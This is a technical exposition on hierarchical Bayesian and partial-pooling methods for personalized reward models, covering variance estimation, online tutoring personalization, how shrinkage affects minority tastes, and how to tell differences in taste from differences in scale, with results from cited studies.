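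On average, customers penalised an out-of-state bank by 3.6 units of reward, and valued a low fixed interest rate at 4.8 units and a low annual fee at 4.0. Either offer would overcome the penalty for the average customer, and the low interest rate would do so by more. But the low fee is the better choice if the bank wants customers keen enough to switch. The covariance matrix shows that customers who cared a lot about low fees also tended to mind an out-of-state bank less, so the combined reward of a low-fee card from such a bank varied more from person to person. About 7.5% of customers valued this card at more than 10 units, compared with 4.5% for the low-interest card. Allenby and colleagues put the correlation between the preferences for low fees and for out-of-state banks at 0.80, but the variances and covariance they report imply about 0.63.

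The mean weights also depend on age, income and gender, so the model pulls each person toward the average for similar people. For example, a customer's expected weight on low fixed interest is 0.85 lower than that of a customer 50 years younger.

The draws for one customer, number 250, show how little can be learned about one person from a short questionnaire. Her weights on a low annual fee and a high rebate could each plausibly be positive or negative. Allenby and colleagues warn that predictions made from her average weights would be overconfident, and recommend computing each prediction for every draw and averaging the results. Anyone who uses a personal reward model to choose between answers could do the same.

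### A penalty on each deviation

Machine-learning researchers often fit the population and the people in one optimisation. They add a ridge penalty, which charges each person for the squared size of her deviation, and maximise

$$\sum_u \Big[\ell_u(\mu+\delta_u) - \gamma\,\delta_u^2\Big]$$

where $\ell_u$ is the log-likelihood of person $u$'s choices. The logarithm of a normal density with variance $\tau^2$ contains the term $-\delta_u^2/(2\tau^2)$, so the penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with $\tau^2 = 1/(2\gamma)$. In the warmth example, $\gamma = 2$. With several features, the penalty becomes $\tfrac12\delta_u^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta_u$. For a fixed $\gamma$, standard training software can handle the whole problem.

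It is tempting to let the software learn $\gamma$ too, but this fails. As written, the objective is largest at $\gamma=0$ whatever the deviations are, because the penalty can only lower it. The result is no pooling. Someone who remembers that the normal density also has a factor of $1/\tau$ will add the missing term for each of the $N$ people:

$$\sum_u \Big[\ell_u(\mu+\delta_u) - \frac{\delta_u^2}{2\tau^2}\Big] - \frac N2\log\tau^2$$

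The objective now fails in the opposite direction, because its maximum is always at complete pooling, however much people differ. If every deviation is zero, the last term grows without limit as $\tau^2$ shrinks, while the other terms stay the same.

In the ratings example, $\tau^2$ collapses quickly. For given deviations, the best $\tau^2$ is their average square, which is the EM update without $v_u$. Starting from the correct value of 100, the updates give 50, 22, 7 and 0.8. If the true variance is more than three times the sampling variance, the objective also has a local peak away from zero, but this peak is below the true variance. For example, when the true variance is four times the sampling variance, the peak is at 2.6 times the sampling variance.

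The joint objective fails because it evaluates each person only at her single best deviation. A very small $\tau^2$ makes the density there very high, but only over a tiny range. The solution is to maximise the *marginal likelihood*, which averages over all the deviations a person might have. EM does this exactly for ratings and approximately for choices.

With the ridge penalty, the analyst instead chooses $\gamma$ on held-out data. She sets aside some of each person's judgments, fits the model to the rest with several values of $\gamma$, and keeps the value that best predicts the held-out judgments. These have to come from people who also have judgments in the training data, because the model gives everyone else the population weights whatever $\gamma$ is. If a person picked one answer out of four, the three resulting pairs should all be held out or all be used for training, because splitting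 them would reveal the chosen answer in the training data. Scoring the predicted probabilities is also better than counting correct predictions, because a model that gives the warmer answer a 62% chance and one that gives it a 72% chance predict the same winner and so get the same count.

One value of $\gamma$ is easy to choose this way, but using a single value means assuming that people vary equally on every feature. Trying values for all 105 entries of the bank's covariance matrix would be impractical, so the case for EM or MCMC gets stronger as more features have their own variances and correlations.

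### Variational fitting

Variational methods also describe each person by a normal distribution, with mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$. They choose both numbers to maximise

$$\sum_u \Big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal N(m_u,v_u)}\,\ell_u(\theta) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_u,v_u)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu,\tau^2)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is higher for distributions that better explain the person's choices. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's distribution is from the population prior and penalises that distance. If the software also maximises over $\tau^2$, the best value is the average of $(m_u-\mu)^2+v_u$, the same update as in EM. Learning everything in one optimisation works here because the objective accounts for the uncertainty about each person.

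Lee and colleagues train a neural network, called an encoder, instead of fitting $m_u$ and $v_u$ separately for each person. The encoder reads a person's comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for each one. Their method combines these by weighting each mean by its precision, just as Bayes' rule combines ratings. The prior is a mixture of normal distributions, which are also learned during training. The distances between a person's distribution and these components determine her weights on the shared reward functions.

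The advantage is speed. Computing a new user's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that run an optimisation for each person. For a million users, that is ten minutes instead of about a day or more. These figures exclude the time a language model needs to process the user's comparisons.

On PRISM, the method predicted 61.8% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary reward model fitted to everybody. The average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy also fell, from 8.4 percentage points with the ordinary model to 2.7 with the method. When Lee and colleagues replaced the learned prior with a standard normal distribution, accuracy fell to 60.2%, almost the same as the ordinary model's.

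However, Lee and colleagues multiply the penalty by a hand-tuned factor, so their method does not estimate $\tau^2$ in the sense of the hierarchical model. The variance it gives for a person is a useful measure of confidence, but need not be her posterior variance. They also report that an earlier variational method, VPL, is prone to *posterior collapse* when feedback is sparse, meaning that its encoder returns nearly the same distribution for everyone, whatever their choices. On PRISM, VPL scored 59.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary reward model.

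### How the methods compare

| Method | Computing | If people hardly differ |
|---|---|---|
| Method of moments | One pass through the data | The estimate of $\tau^2$ is often exactly zero |
| EM with Laplace | Tens or hundreds of rounds | $\tau^2$ creeps toward zero and never reaches it |
| MCMC | Thousands of rounds | The draws cover a range of small values |
| Ridge penalty | One fit for each value of $\gamma$ tried | The largest $\gamma$ tried usually wins |
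| Variational encoder | Long training, then one pass per person | The encoder may ignore a person's choices |

None of these methods can make up for having too few people. Even if the analyst knew everyone's true weights, the estimate of $\tau^2$ from ten people would have a standard error of nearly half its value, compared with about 4% for a thousand people. Noisy judgments increase the error. Full Bayes is most useful when there are few people because it carries the uncertainty into every prediction, but with so few people its answer depends a lot on the analyst's prior for $\tau^2$. With hundreds of people, the choice of method matters much less, as Huber and Train found with their electricity customers.

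Estimating $\tau^2$ as exactly zero is worse than an ordinary misestimate. In the ratings example, an estimate four times too low or four times too high raises the expected error at four ratings from 50 to 68, while an estimate of zero raises it to 100. A zero estimate also keeps everyone's shrinkage weight at zero however many ratings they give, so someone who has given 36 ratings still gets the population's answer, with ten times the error of a well-fitted model. An analyst with few people in the data should therefore prefer a small positive value, or a prior on $\tau^2$ that rules out zero.

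### Walking suggestions in a running trial

Once the analyst has estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, serving a new user is easy because her judgments update only her own posterior. But a growing service has to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ while serving its users.

Tomkins and colleagues faced this problem with the app that learns when to suggest a walk, since people joined their trial at different times. The first version of their work, *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020), re-estimates the between-person covariance and the noise variance at every update by maximising the marginal likelihood, a form of empirical Bayes. It sets the prior on the population mean in advance, because that prior's influence fades as data accumulate. The between-person variance stays influential however many people join, so the effect of a bad initial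 guess would not fade.

The outcomes are log step counts, modeled as normally distributed, so the marginal likelihood has an exact formula. Outcomes from different people are correlated only through the uncertain population mean, while outcomes from the same person are also correlated through that person's deviation from the mean. The calculation needs a matrix with a row and a column for every observation, which is manageable for a clinical trial but far too large for a chatbot with millions of users.

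Tomkins and colleagues work out the case of two users and one feature, which shows how the between-person variance controls pooling. Suppose that the noise variance and the prior variance of the population mean are both 1, and the prior mean is 0. One user has two observations that average 1, and the other has eight that average 3. If the between-person variance is very large, the first user's estimate is 1.0, her own average. With a variance of 1 it is 1.10, with a variance of 0.1 it is 1.92, and with a variance of zero both users get 2.36.

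The app chooses each suggestion by *Thompson sampling*, which means it draws one set of weights from the user's posterior and takes the action that is best under that draw. It varies its suggestions when it has little data on a user, which helps it learn about her, and mostly suggests what works once it has more. Tomkins and colleagues report that in simulations based on an earlier trial, the method's *regret*, the total reward lost by not always taking the best action, was on average 26% lower than that of the best existing method. A pilot in a live trial showed that the method could run in real time and gave some preliminary evidence that it helps.

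### A tutor that learns from earlier students

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) applies the same idea to chatbot answers and Bradley–Terry choices. Students arrive one at a time, and each asks a tutoring chatbot 24 questions and doesn't return. For each question, the CODuel algorithm picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof, a worked example or a set of numbered steps, and the student chooses between the two answers. CODuel starts with no data.

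Each student has seven weights, one for each style and one for a separate language model's score of how well each style suits the question. The population prior is a mixture of up to 16 learned normal distributions and one broad distribution centred on zero, which covers students unlike any earlier ones. The broad distribution's mixture weight is at least $20/(20+n)$ after $n$ students, which is 50% after 20 students and about 5% after 350.

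During a session, the algorithm updates a Laplace approximation for each part of the mixture after every choice and gives more weight to the parts that explain the student's choices well. After the session, it refits the mixture with a few rounds of EM. EM normally averages people's estimates to get each part's new mean, but when a prior is narrow, everybody's estimate stays close to the current mean, so the average hardly moves. Puech and colleagues instead fit each part's mean directly to the pooled choices of the students who seem to belong to it.

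As a safeguard, a second learner uses no data from earlier students and begins each session from the same broad prior. The algorithm uses the population prior to choose styles only if that prior has predicted completed students' choices better than this learner has.

Puech and colleagues tested the algorithm on three groups of 350 students, with topics and profiles they had not used to design it. Language models played all the students, each from a short written profile. Regret for one question is the sum of how far each displayed answer falls short of the best answer for that student. The two styles have to differ, so even a perfect algorithm has some regret. Subtracting this minimum gives *excess* regret. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced excess regret compared with choosing pairs at random.

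| Method | Eight new profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 17 | 31 | 33 |
| Each student separately | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Learned mean, preset spread | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best weights for each student, in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Partial pooling clearly beat both simple methods, and the best of all the other methods scored 33, 38 and 38. Its advantage grew as more students arrived. Its excess regret was 14–16% lower than that of the same learner trained on each student separately over the first quarter of the students, and 27–31% lower over the last quarter.

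Allowing for the spread of students' tastes mattered more than capturing the shape of their distribution. Replacing the mixture with one narrow distribution, which allows for little difference between students, raised excess regret by 9% to 30%. A single normal distribution with a learned covariance raised it by 7% for the eight profiles and lowered it by about 2% in the other two groups. A mixture may suit a population with distinct types better, but here a plain hierarchical model would have done about as well.

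The third method in the table learns the population mean from earlier students, but the researchers tuned its between-person variance beforehand on other students. In the group with eight profiles, it did worse than learning each student separately. Retuning the variance on that same group raised the method's score only from 23 to 24, so a poor choice of variance doesn't explain the worse result. This method also chooses styles by Thompson sampling. When Puech and colleagues tried a form of Thompson sampling in their own algorithm, excess regret rose by 22% on their development students, because every badly chosen answer counts as regret.

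### When there is nothing to learn from others

Puech and colleagues also tested populations in which data from earlier students doesn't help. In a numerical simulation, they drew every user's weights from the same broad distribution that the separate learner already assumes, so the mixture could only match this learner or do worse. Without the safeguard, excess regret was 13% higher than with separate learning, because the mixture had fitted noise. With the safeguard, the difference was 0.3%, well within what chance could produce. Every other method that shares information between users raised excess regret by at least 48%.

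In a second test, they shuffled the styles separately for each simulated student, so that one student's liking for proofs became another's liking for analogies. The algorithm stayed within 1% of separate learning with or without the safeguard. In the three main groups, removing the safeguard made little difference and slightly improved the results in one, so keeping it does little harm and protects against a population model that doesn't fit.

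All this evidence comes from simulated users. One language model, gpt-6-luna, made the students' choices, and its choice probabilities were also used to measure how good each answer was for the student. As a check, two researchers judged 204 comparisons as they thought the described student would. The model's choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. But one of them had written the profiles, and neither was a student of the kind described. CODuel again came first in all three groups when a different language model played the students, which shows that the ranking doesn't depend on using gpt-6-luna.

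A deeper problem is that the profiles for two of the groups combine a few traits from one template, so the researchers built in shared structure for the algorithm to find. Real students may have less in common. The benefits also varied among the eight new profiles. The algorithm removed 61% of excess regret for a humanities graduate and 29% for a student retaking the course. Puech and colleagues acknowledge that students may not prefer what helps them learn, and they measured neither learning nor satisfaction.

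Real sessions may also be much shorter than 24 questions, and few people would want to compare two answers every time. Puech and colleagues varied the session length on their development students. The algorithm still had 28–34% less excess regret than separate learning in most settings, including some with only three questions. The gain was smaller, in one case only 6%, when sessions were short and choices were very noisy.

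## What people are pulled toward, and who loses by it

CODuel's safeguard checks whether the population prior has helped students on average. A prior can pass that check and still make the estimate of a particular student's preferences worse, because it pulls that estimate toward what most people like. The justification for this is an assumption called *exchangeability*.

People are exchangeable to an analyst if swapping their names would not change what she believes about their preference weights before she sees their judgments. Formally, the joint distribution of the weights is the same for every reordering $\pi$ of the people:

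$$p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N) = p(\theta_{\pi(1)},\dots,\theta_{\pi(N)})$$

In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for groups of any size, the weights behave like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. This justifies giving everyone the same prior, but making that prior normal is a separate assumption.

Exchangeability describes what the analyst knows, and people can be exchangeable without being alike. A population split into two opposed groups is exchangeable if nobody can tell in advance who belongs to which. Knowing people's countries breaks exchangeability if tastes differ between countries, and knowing how often they rate answers breaks it if frequent raters want different things. The analyst can then assume only that people with the same known characteristics are exchangeable.

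### One person in ten

In a hypothetical population, 90% of people have a weight of 1 on answer length and 10% have a weight of −1. The two answers in each comparison differ by one unit of length, so majority members choose the longer answer 73% of the time and minority members 27%. The weights have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36. Under a normal prior with this mean and variance, the minority's weight is three standard deviations below the mean, and only about one person in 740 would have a weight that low.

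A minority member who chooses the short answer in all three of her comparisons gets a posterior mode of 0.20, so the model still predicts that she prefers long answers. Under the switching rule for the hierarchical Bradley–Terry model, the prediction changes only when her short choices outnumber her long ones by more than $2\mu/\tau^2 = 4.4$, which takes about ten comparisons on average.

The table shows the percentage of people whose preferred length each method gets wrong. The two-type prior is the ideal case, in which the analyst knows the size and taste of both groups but not which group each person belongs to.

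| Judgments | Own data only, everyone | Normal prior, minority | Normal prior, everyone | Two-type prior, minority | Two-type prior, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.8 | 100 | 10.0 | 61 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 79 | 8.0 | 41 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 4.8 | 34 | 3.6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 21 | 1.1 | 8 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 |

With five judgments per person, the normal prior makes fewer mistakes overall than separate models do, but all of the gain goes to the majority, whose error rate falls from 12% to 0.1%. The minority's error rate rises from 12% to 79%, and this loss shrinks only as its members supply more judgments of their own.

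The defence of shrinkage is that any method will get some people wrong. Even the two-type prior, which makes the fewest mistakes possible, gets 41% of the minority wrong after five judgments, because a few short choices often come from majority members. The defence doesn't need exchangeability either. The James–Stein guarantee on total error, which *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) stresses, holds for any fixed set of true values, including two opposed groups. But the majority has nine times the minority's weight in that total.

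### Minorities in trained reward models

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in neural reward models. It used two benchmarks, each split into a majority and a minority. Personal-LLM has simulated users, and DSP contains several styles of preference. The reported accuracies imply that the minority supplied 15% of the test comparisons. VPL, GPO and P-RLHF are existing methods for personal reward models. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

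| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry training | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

An accuracy of 31% is much worse than guessing. The models must have learned the majority's taste and applied it to people who wanted the opposite, even though VPL and GPO are supposed to adapt to each user. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, since most of the comparisons, and therefore most of the updates, come from people with common tastes. This imbalance has much the same effect as the hierarchical model's explicit prior.

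PAFO trains a specialised reward model for each group, then trains one model to reproduce the specialists' predictions. It needs group labels during training but not afterwards. Compared with standard training, it more than doubled the minority's accuracy on DSP and left the majority's unchanged. Reweighting the training data helped the minority almost as much, but lowered the majority's accuracy by two points.

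*P-GenRM* (2026) reports no such gap on PRISM. It sorts users into clusters of very unequal size, and its accuracy is 65.2% when every cluster counts equally and 65.3% when every judgment does. This suggests that the model doesn't serve small clusters much worse, but users in a small cluster don't necessarily want the opposite of what most people want, and only users who do are at risk of having their preferences systematically reversed.

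The features can also disadvantage a minority before any prior on the weights is applied. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender system that compresses everyone's ratings into a few shared dimensions. If the majority and the minority care about entirely separate things, and the system tolerates some error, it can drop the minority's dimensions. Minority users then get popular items they don't like, while majority users get their favourites. A reward model that learns a handful of features from everybody's comparisons runs the same risk. Collecting more judgments from a minority member won't help if no feature captures what she wants.

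### Using what the analyst knows about a person

The credit-card model gave each customer a prior mean that depended on her age, income and gender. In general, such a prior has the form

$$\theta_u \sim \mathcal{N}(\Gamma z_u,\ \Sigma)$$

Here $z_u$ lists person $u$'s known characteristics, such as country or age. The matrix $\Gamma$ describes how these characteristics shift the average weights, and the analyst estimates it along with the other parameters.

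In the example of long and short answers, suppose that 20% of people speak a certain language, and that 40% of them are in the minority that prefers short answers, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. If the model has a mean for each language group and a common variance within groups, a speaker of this language must choose short answers two more times than long ones before the model predicts that she prefers them. This margin was five for everyone under the single prior, and it is now eight for people who don't speak the language. The new prior therefore helps the four fifths of the minority who speak the language and harms the other fifth, because the model takes longer to recognize their preference. If each group also has its own variance, the margin for this fifth rises to 20. Group priors also require personal information that users may not want to give.

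Goeken, Kurz and Steiner (2021), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Choice Models*, tested country priors on 4,026 people in France, Germany, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom. Each person chose 15 times from three summer tyres and the option not to buy, and the model had 44 weights per person. Of the 176 estimated country effects, 70 had 95% intervals that excluded zero. Yet including country made almost no difference to how well the model predicted a held-out choice. The intervals for the share of correct predictions were 51.5–53.2% without country and 51.6–53.3% with it. Average tastes evidently differed much less between countries than individual tastes did within them. The test also favours the prior without country, because the model could learn from each person's 14 other choices. A country prior should help most with new users, who have made no choices yet.

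### Priors of other shapes

A mixture of normals can represent distinct groups even when the analyst doesn't know who belongs to which:

$$f(\theta) = \sum_m p_m\, \mathcal{N}(\theta \mid b_m, W_m)$$

As with CODuel's prior, a person's estimate shrinks toward the components that explain her choices well instead of toward the overall mean. The two-type prior in the table is the limiting case, where each component has no spread. With that prior, the prediction changes after three more short choices than long ones, instead of five.

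Mixtures have more parameters to estimate. With 44 weights, every extra component adds 44 means and 990 variances and covariances, and a small minority provides little data for its own component. Goeken and colleagues started their mixture with nine components, but only one remained after sampling, and the model predicted no better than a single normal. They also fitted a *Dirichlet process mixture*, which treats the number of components as unknown. It also found only one, but it predicted about two percentage points more of the left-out choices than the other two models because it pulled people harder toward the mean. It matched only 74% of the choices used for fitting, against 81% for the other two, which had fitted more noise. Goeken and colleagues cite earlier studies in which mixtures predicted better, so the result may be specific to tyres.

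*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two shapes for the distribution of chatbot users' preferences. Its system asks a new user five questions about how she would like a problem explained, then predicts her preferences on all 15 of its criteria. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, which assigns her to one of several types. The other uses Bayesian linear regression to predict each preference from the ones she has stated, as one would if preferences followed a single multivariate normal. If she doesn't want a conversational tone, for example, the regression predicts that she probably wants formal definitions.

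The linear model did better on all four sets of problems. With it, the final answers captured 77–87% of the gain that complete knowledge of the user's preferences would bring, compared with 72–82% for answers written for the average user. The linear model's advantage is evidence against the simple idea that people come in types, but weak evidence about minorities, because the users were simulated and Bose and colleagues had removed any criterion that fewer than three users cared about.

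*Heavy-tailed* priors, such as Student's $t$ distribution, suit lone eccentrics better than groups. A normal prior pulls harder the further someone is from the mean. The pull of a $t$ distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and scale $s$ is

$$\frac{(\nu+1)(\theta_u-\mu)}{\nu s^2 + (\theta_u-\mu)^2}$$

which rises at first and then fades toward zero. In the ratings example, where four ratings get half the weight, a normal prior moves an average of 80 to 70 and an average of 100 to 80. A $t$ prior with four degrees of freedom and the same variance gives 66.5 and 84.8, so it shrinks the ordinary person more and the exceptional one less.

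Heavy-tailed priors can backfire when the data are choices. If someone has always chosen the short answer, the likelihood is nearly the same for a strong dislike of long answers as for an extreme one, so only the prior limits her estimate. Under a Cauchy prior, the $t$ distribution with one degree of freedom, her posterior mean doesn't exist.

### Limits on how far an estimate moves

Efron and Morris's limited translation also protects exceptional people. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) calls it clever but "ad-hoc", and agrees with its aim of giving shared information less weight when there is reason to think someone is exceptional. The paper also points out that the shared information was very good in the baseball data, where predicting the average of all the batters, .265, for every player worked far better than using each player's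 own record.

In the example of long and short answers, someone who chooses the short answer three times out of four has an estimate of −1.10 from her own data, with a standard error of 1.15. The normal prior moves this to 0.32, which predicts that she prefers long answers. Efron and Morris's baseball limit of 0.68 standard errors would stop it at −0.31, which predicts that she prefers short ones. But 55% of the people with this record belong to the majority, who prefer long answers, so the limit would mislead more people than it helped. The limit also can't be applied to anyone who has always chosen the same way, because her own data give an infinite estimate and no finite estimate is within a set distance of it.

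*Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives the idea a firmer basis. It estimates the prior from the data without assuming a shape, then modifies it using Hodges and Lehmann's 1952 principle of minimising the average risk subject to a cap on the worst case. With enough people, the resulting rule's average and worst-case errors approach those of a rule based on the true prior. The analyst still has to decide how much average accuracy to give up, and the paper's examples do not settle that choice.

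### Toward the average, or toward equal weights

In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007) kept the population mean as the target and changed only how the amount of shrinkage is set. In hierarchical Bayes, that amount depends partly on the priors the analyst chooses for the population mean and covariance. Their method instead minimises a convex loss function that needs no such settings from the analyst. Overall, it beat standard hierarchical Bayes on simulated and real data, for both ratings and choices. The hierarchical Bayes models had the vague priors that marketers normally use, so better-chosen priors might close the gap. People with minority tastes gain little from a better amount of shrinkage if the target is still the majority's taste.

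A developer can also fix the target in advance. *The Missing Coefficients* does this with an equal-weights prior, a Dirichlet distribution over positive weights that add up to one. No majority can dominate the prior because it uses nobody's data, but equal weights may not match anyone's taste. The method uses a person's estimated weights to blend models that were each trained on one attribute. With 100 comparisons, simulated personas preferred this blend to an equal blend in 64–92% of decided cases, depending on the task. But they preferred it less often than a blend from the same choice model fitted by maximum likelihood, without the prior. In that comparison, they chose the version with the prior in only 28% of decided cases on radiology summaries, 45% on image captions and 43% on stories. With 500 comparisons, they chose it in 44–46% of decided cases, so its disadvantage on the summaries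 shrank as the prior's influence faded.

The prior had the advantage of making the estimated weights vary less between samples of a persona's choices. The weights that predict best also don't necessarily give the best blend, so the comparison doesn't directly measure errors in the weights.

### Estimates that are too alike

Even with a well-chosen prior, shrunken estimates understate how much people differ. In the ratings example, people's true averages have a variance of 100, but the shrunken estimates have a variance of only $w\tau^2 = 50$. About 6.7% of people have a true average above 75, compared with 1.7% of the shrunken estimates and 14% of the raw averages.

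The problem is worse for reversals. In the warmth example, about one person in six prefers cooler answers, but with four comparisons per person, the model predicts that everyone prefers warm answers. A developer who counted reversals from these predictions would find none.

In 1984 the statistician Thomas Louis worked out a correction that spreads the estimates out until their variance matches the estimated variance of the true values. In the ratings example, the correction multiplies each person's deviation from the mean by $\sqrt{w}$ instead of $w$, so someone whose ratings average 80 gets an estimate of 74.1 instead of 70. The expected squared error rises from 50 to 58.6, still well below the 100 of the raw averages. In 1998 Wei Shen and Louis showed that no single set of estimates is best for individual values, rankings and the overall distribution at once, and proposed a compromise that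 does reasonably well on all three.

The shrunken estimate still has the smallest error for predicting one person's choices, but it is a mistake to use it to count the people with a negative weight. The analyst can instead read their share directly from the fitted population distribution, or average each person's posterior probability of a negative weight. If the model is right, both methods give about one in six.

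### When people who judge little are different

Partial pooling shrinks people with few judgments the most, so it matters whether they resemble everyone else. Standard methods assume that the precision of a person's estimate is unrelated to her true weight. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, gives an example where this assumption fails, using American data on neighbourhoods and poor children's later incomes. Neighbourhoods with few poor children have noisy estimates, and their poor children tend to do better, so standard shrinkage pulls these estimates toward an average that is too low for them. For a few of the 15 measures of mobility, choosing neighbourhoods by shrunken estimates gave worse results on average than choosing by the raw ones.

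The same could happen with chatbot ratings. Suppose half of users rate 100 formal answers each and the other half rate four. The frequent raters' true averages centre on 66 and the occasional raters' on 54, with a standard deviation of 10 within each half. A model with a single normal prior estimates the population mean as about 62, closer to the frequent raters' mean because their averages are more precise. An occasional rater whose four ratings average 54, the mean for her group, gets an estimate of about 57. Nearly all occasional raters get estimates higher than the mean true average of people with the same record, so collecting data from more occasional raters doesn't remove the bias.

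Chen's remedy shrinks each estimate toward the average for units with the same precision, and lets the spread depend on precision too. In a simulation based on the neighbourhood data, this achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error on every measure. Standard shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% on some measures. The remedy requires estimating two extra curves, which takes many people with different amounts of data, and it isn't always necessary. On the mobility measure that a real housing programme used, the relationship with precision was mild, and standard shrinkage still beat the raw estimates. An analyst with preference data can check whether precision predicts taste by plotting people's own estimates against their standard errors and seeing whether the average changes along the plot.

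When the data are choices, people with strong tastes give less information per comparison, so information depends on taste even if everybody judges the same number of answers. This affects two-step methods that first estimate each person's weight and then shrink the estimates. Fitting the hierarchical Bradley–Terry model directly to the choices avoids the problem, because the likelihood accounts for how the information depends on the weight. Direct fitting does not help if occasional raters have different tastes from frequent ones, unless the prior also depends on how much people rate.

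The model pulls people who never rate anything all the way to the average taste of those who do. The existing ratings can't show whether that average suits them, so a developer would have to ask a random sample of these users to compare a few answers.

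## Telling differences in taste from differences in scale

Someone who chooses the formal answer 55% of the time may hardly care about formality, or she may care a lot but click carelessly. The first explanation is about taste and the second is about scale, which is how strongly a given reward difference affects a person's choices. Both can produce the same choices, which limits what an analyst can conclude from the between-person variance.

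### Why choices reveal only a product

Let $b_u$ be the weights that describe person $u$'s taste, and let $s_u$, a positive number, be her scale. Her chance of preferring one answer to another is

$$\sigma\big(s_u\, b_u^\top d\big)$$

Doubling a person's scale $s_u$ and halving their taste weights $b_u$ changes no choice probability. Hess and Rose therefore point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that an analyst who sets the scale to 1 has estimated the product $\theta_u = s_u b_u$. A person with a taste weight of 2 on formality and a scale of 0.5 chooses the formal answer 73% of the time, and so does a person with a taste weight of 1 and a scale of 1. Collecting more choices would make the estimate of 73% more precise, but it would not separate taste from scale.

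With several features, choices reveal the ratios between the weights. Suppose one person's weights are 2 on accuracy and 1 on formality, and another's are 0.5 and 0.25. Both would give up one unit of accuracy for two units of formality, so they rank every pair of answers alike. But when two answers differ only by one unit of accuracy, the first person picks the more accurate one 88% of the time and the second 62%. The second person may be careless, may have weak preferences, or may care about something the features leave out. Showing her the same pair twice would help with the last possibility, because a stable liking for an unmeasured quality produces the same choice both times, but it would not separate carelessness from weak preferences.

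Differences in scale also affect the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If everybody has the same taste $b$ and scales have mean 1 and variance $v$, the covariance of the weights is $v\,bb^\top$. With weights of 2 and 1 and a scale variance of 0.25, the variances are 1 and 0.25, and the correlation is exactly 1. The same matrix would result if everyone had the same scale and people who valued accuracy more also valued formality more. An analyst who assumes independent weights cannot represent this correlation and will mistake differences in scale for separate differences in taste on each feature.

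### The generalized logit and its critics

Economists have tried to measure scale and taste separately. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, gave each person a scale with a lognormal distribution, as well as the usual normal deviation:

$$\theta_u = s_u\,\mu + \big(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s_u\big)\,\delta_u$$

The parameter $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the scale multiplies both the mean and a person's deviation from it, and at 1 it multiplies only the mean. Without the deviations, the model describes all differences between people with a single number, the spread of the scales, whereas a full covariance matrix for ten features has 55 distinct entries.

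Fiebig and colleagues fitted the models to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. In all ten, a model with varying scale beat the ordinary mixed logit on two criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. The models with varying scale better described people who decide almost entirely on one attribute and people who choose nearly at random. In a 2007 working-paper version, they also simulated 20 datasets based on a survey about pap smears. The true value of the parameter for the spread of scale across people was 0.890, and the average estimate was 0.891. At that spread, a person one standard deviation above the middle has almost six times the scale of a person one below it. But the simulated data came from the model itself, so this test shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

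Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, reject the usual interpretation of these results. In nearly all applications, analysts assume that the deviations $\delta_u$ are uncorrelated, so the spread of the scales is the only parameter that can produce correlation between weights, and it absorbs every correlation in the data, whatever the cause. For example, people who respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient fridge also respond strongly to cheap financing, while people who dislike borrowing may prefer the rebate. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, we can't tell how much comes from scale and how much from either of these patterns. A mixed logit with a full covariance matrix already allows for scale, and Hess and Train describe the generalized logit as a restricted version of it.

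Hess and Train also object to the common shortcut of not scaling the constants that represent a person's general liking for an option, such as a brand. Fiebig and colleagues left these constants unscaled because their estimates often diverged when they scaled them. Hess and Train argue that such a model no longer represents scale, because noisier choices reflect all of a person's preferences more weakly, including her preferences for brands.

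Both sides agree that differences in scale are observationally equivalent to raising or lowering all of a person's weights in proportion, as the working paper itself states. The critics are right about the interpretation, since only the assumption that scales are lognormal and tastes normal separates differences in scale from differences in taste. The better fit still suggests that a normal population prior gives too little probability to people with very large or very small weights. Hess and Rose likewise attribute the better fit to a more flexible distribution.

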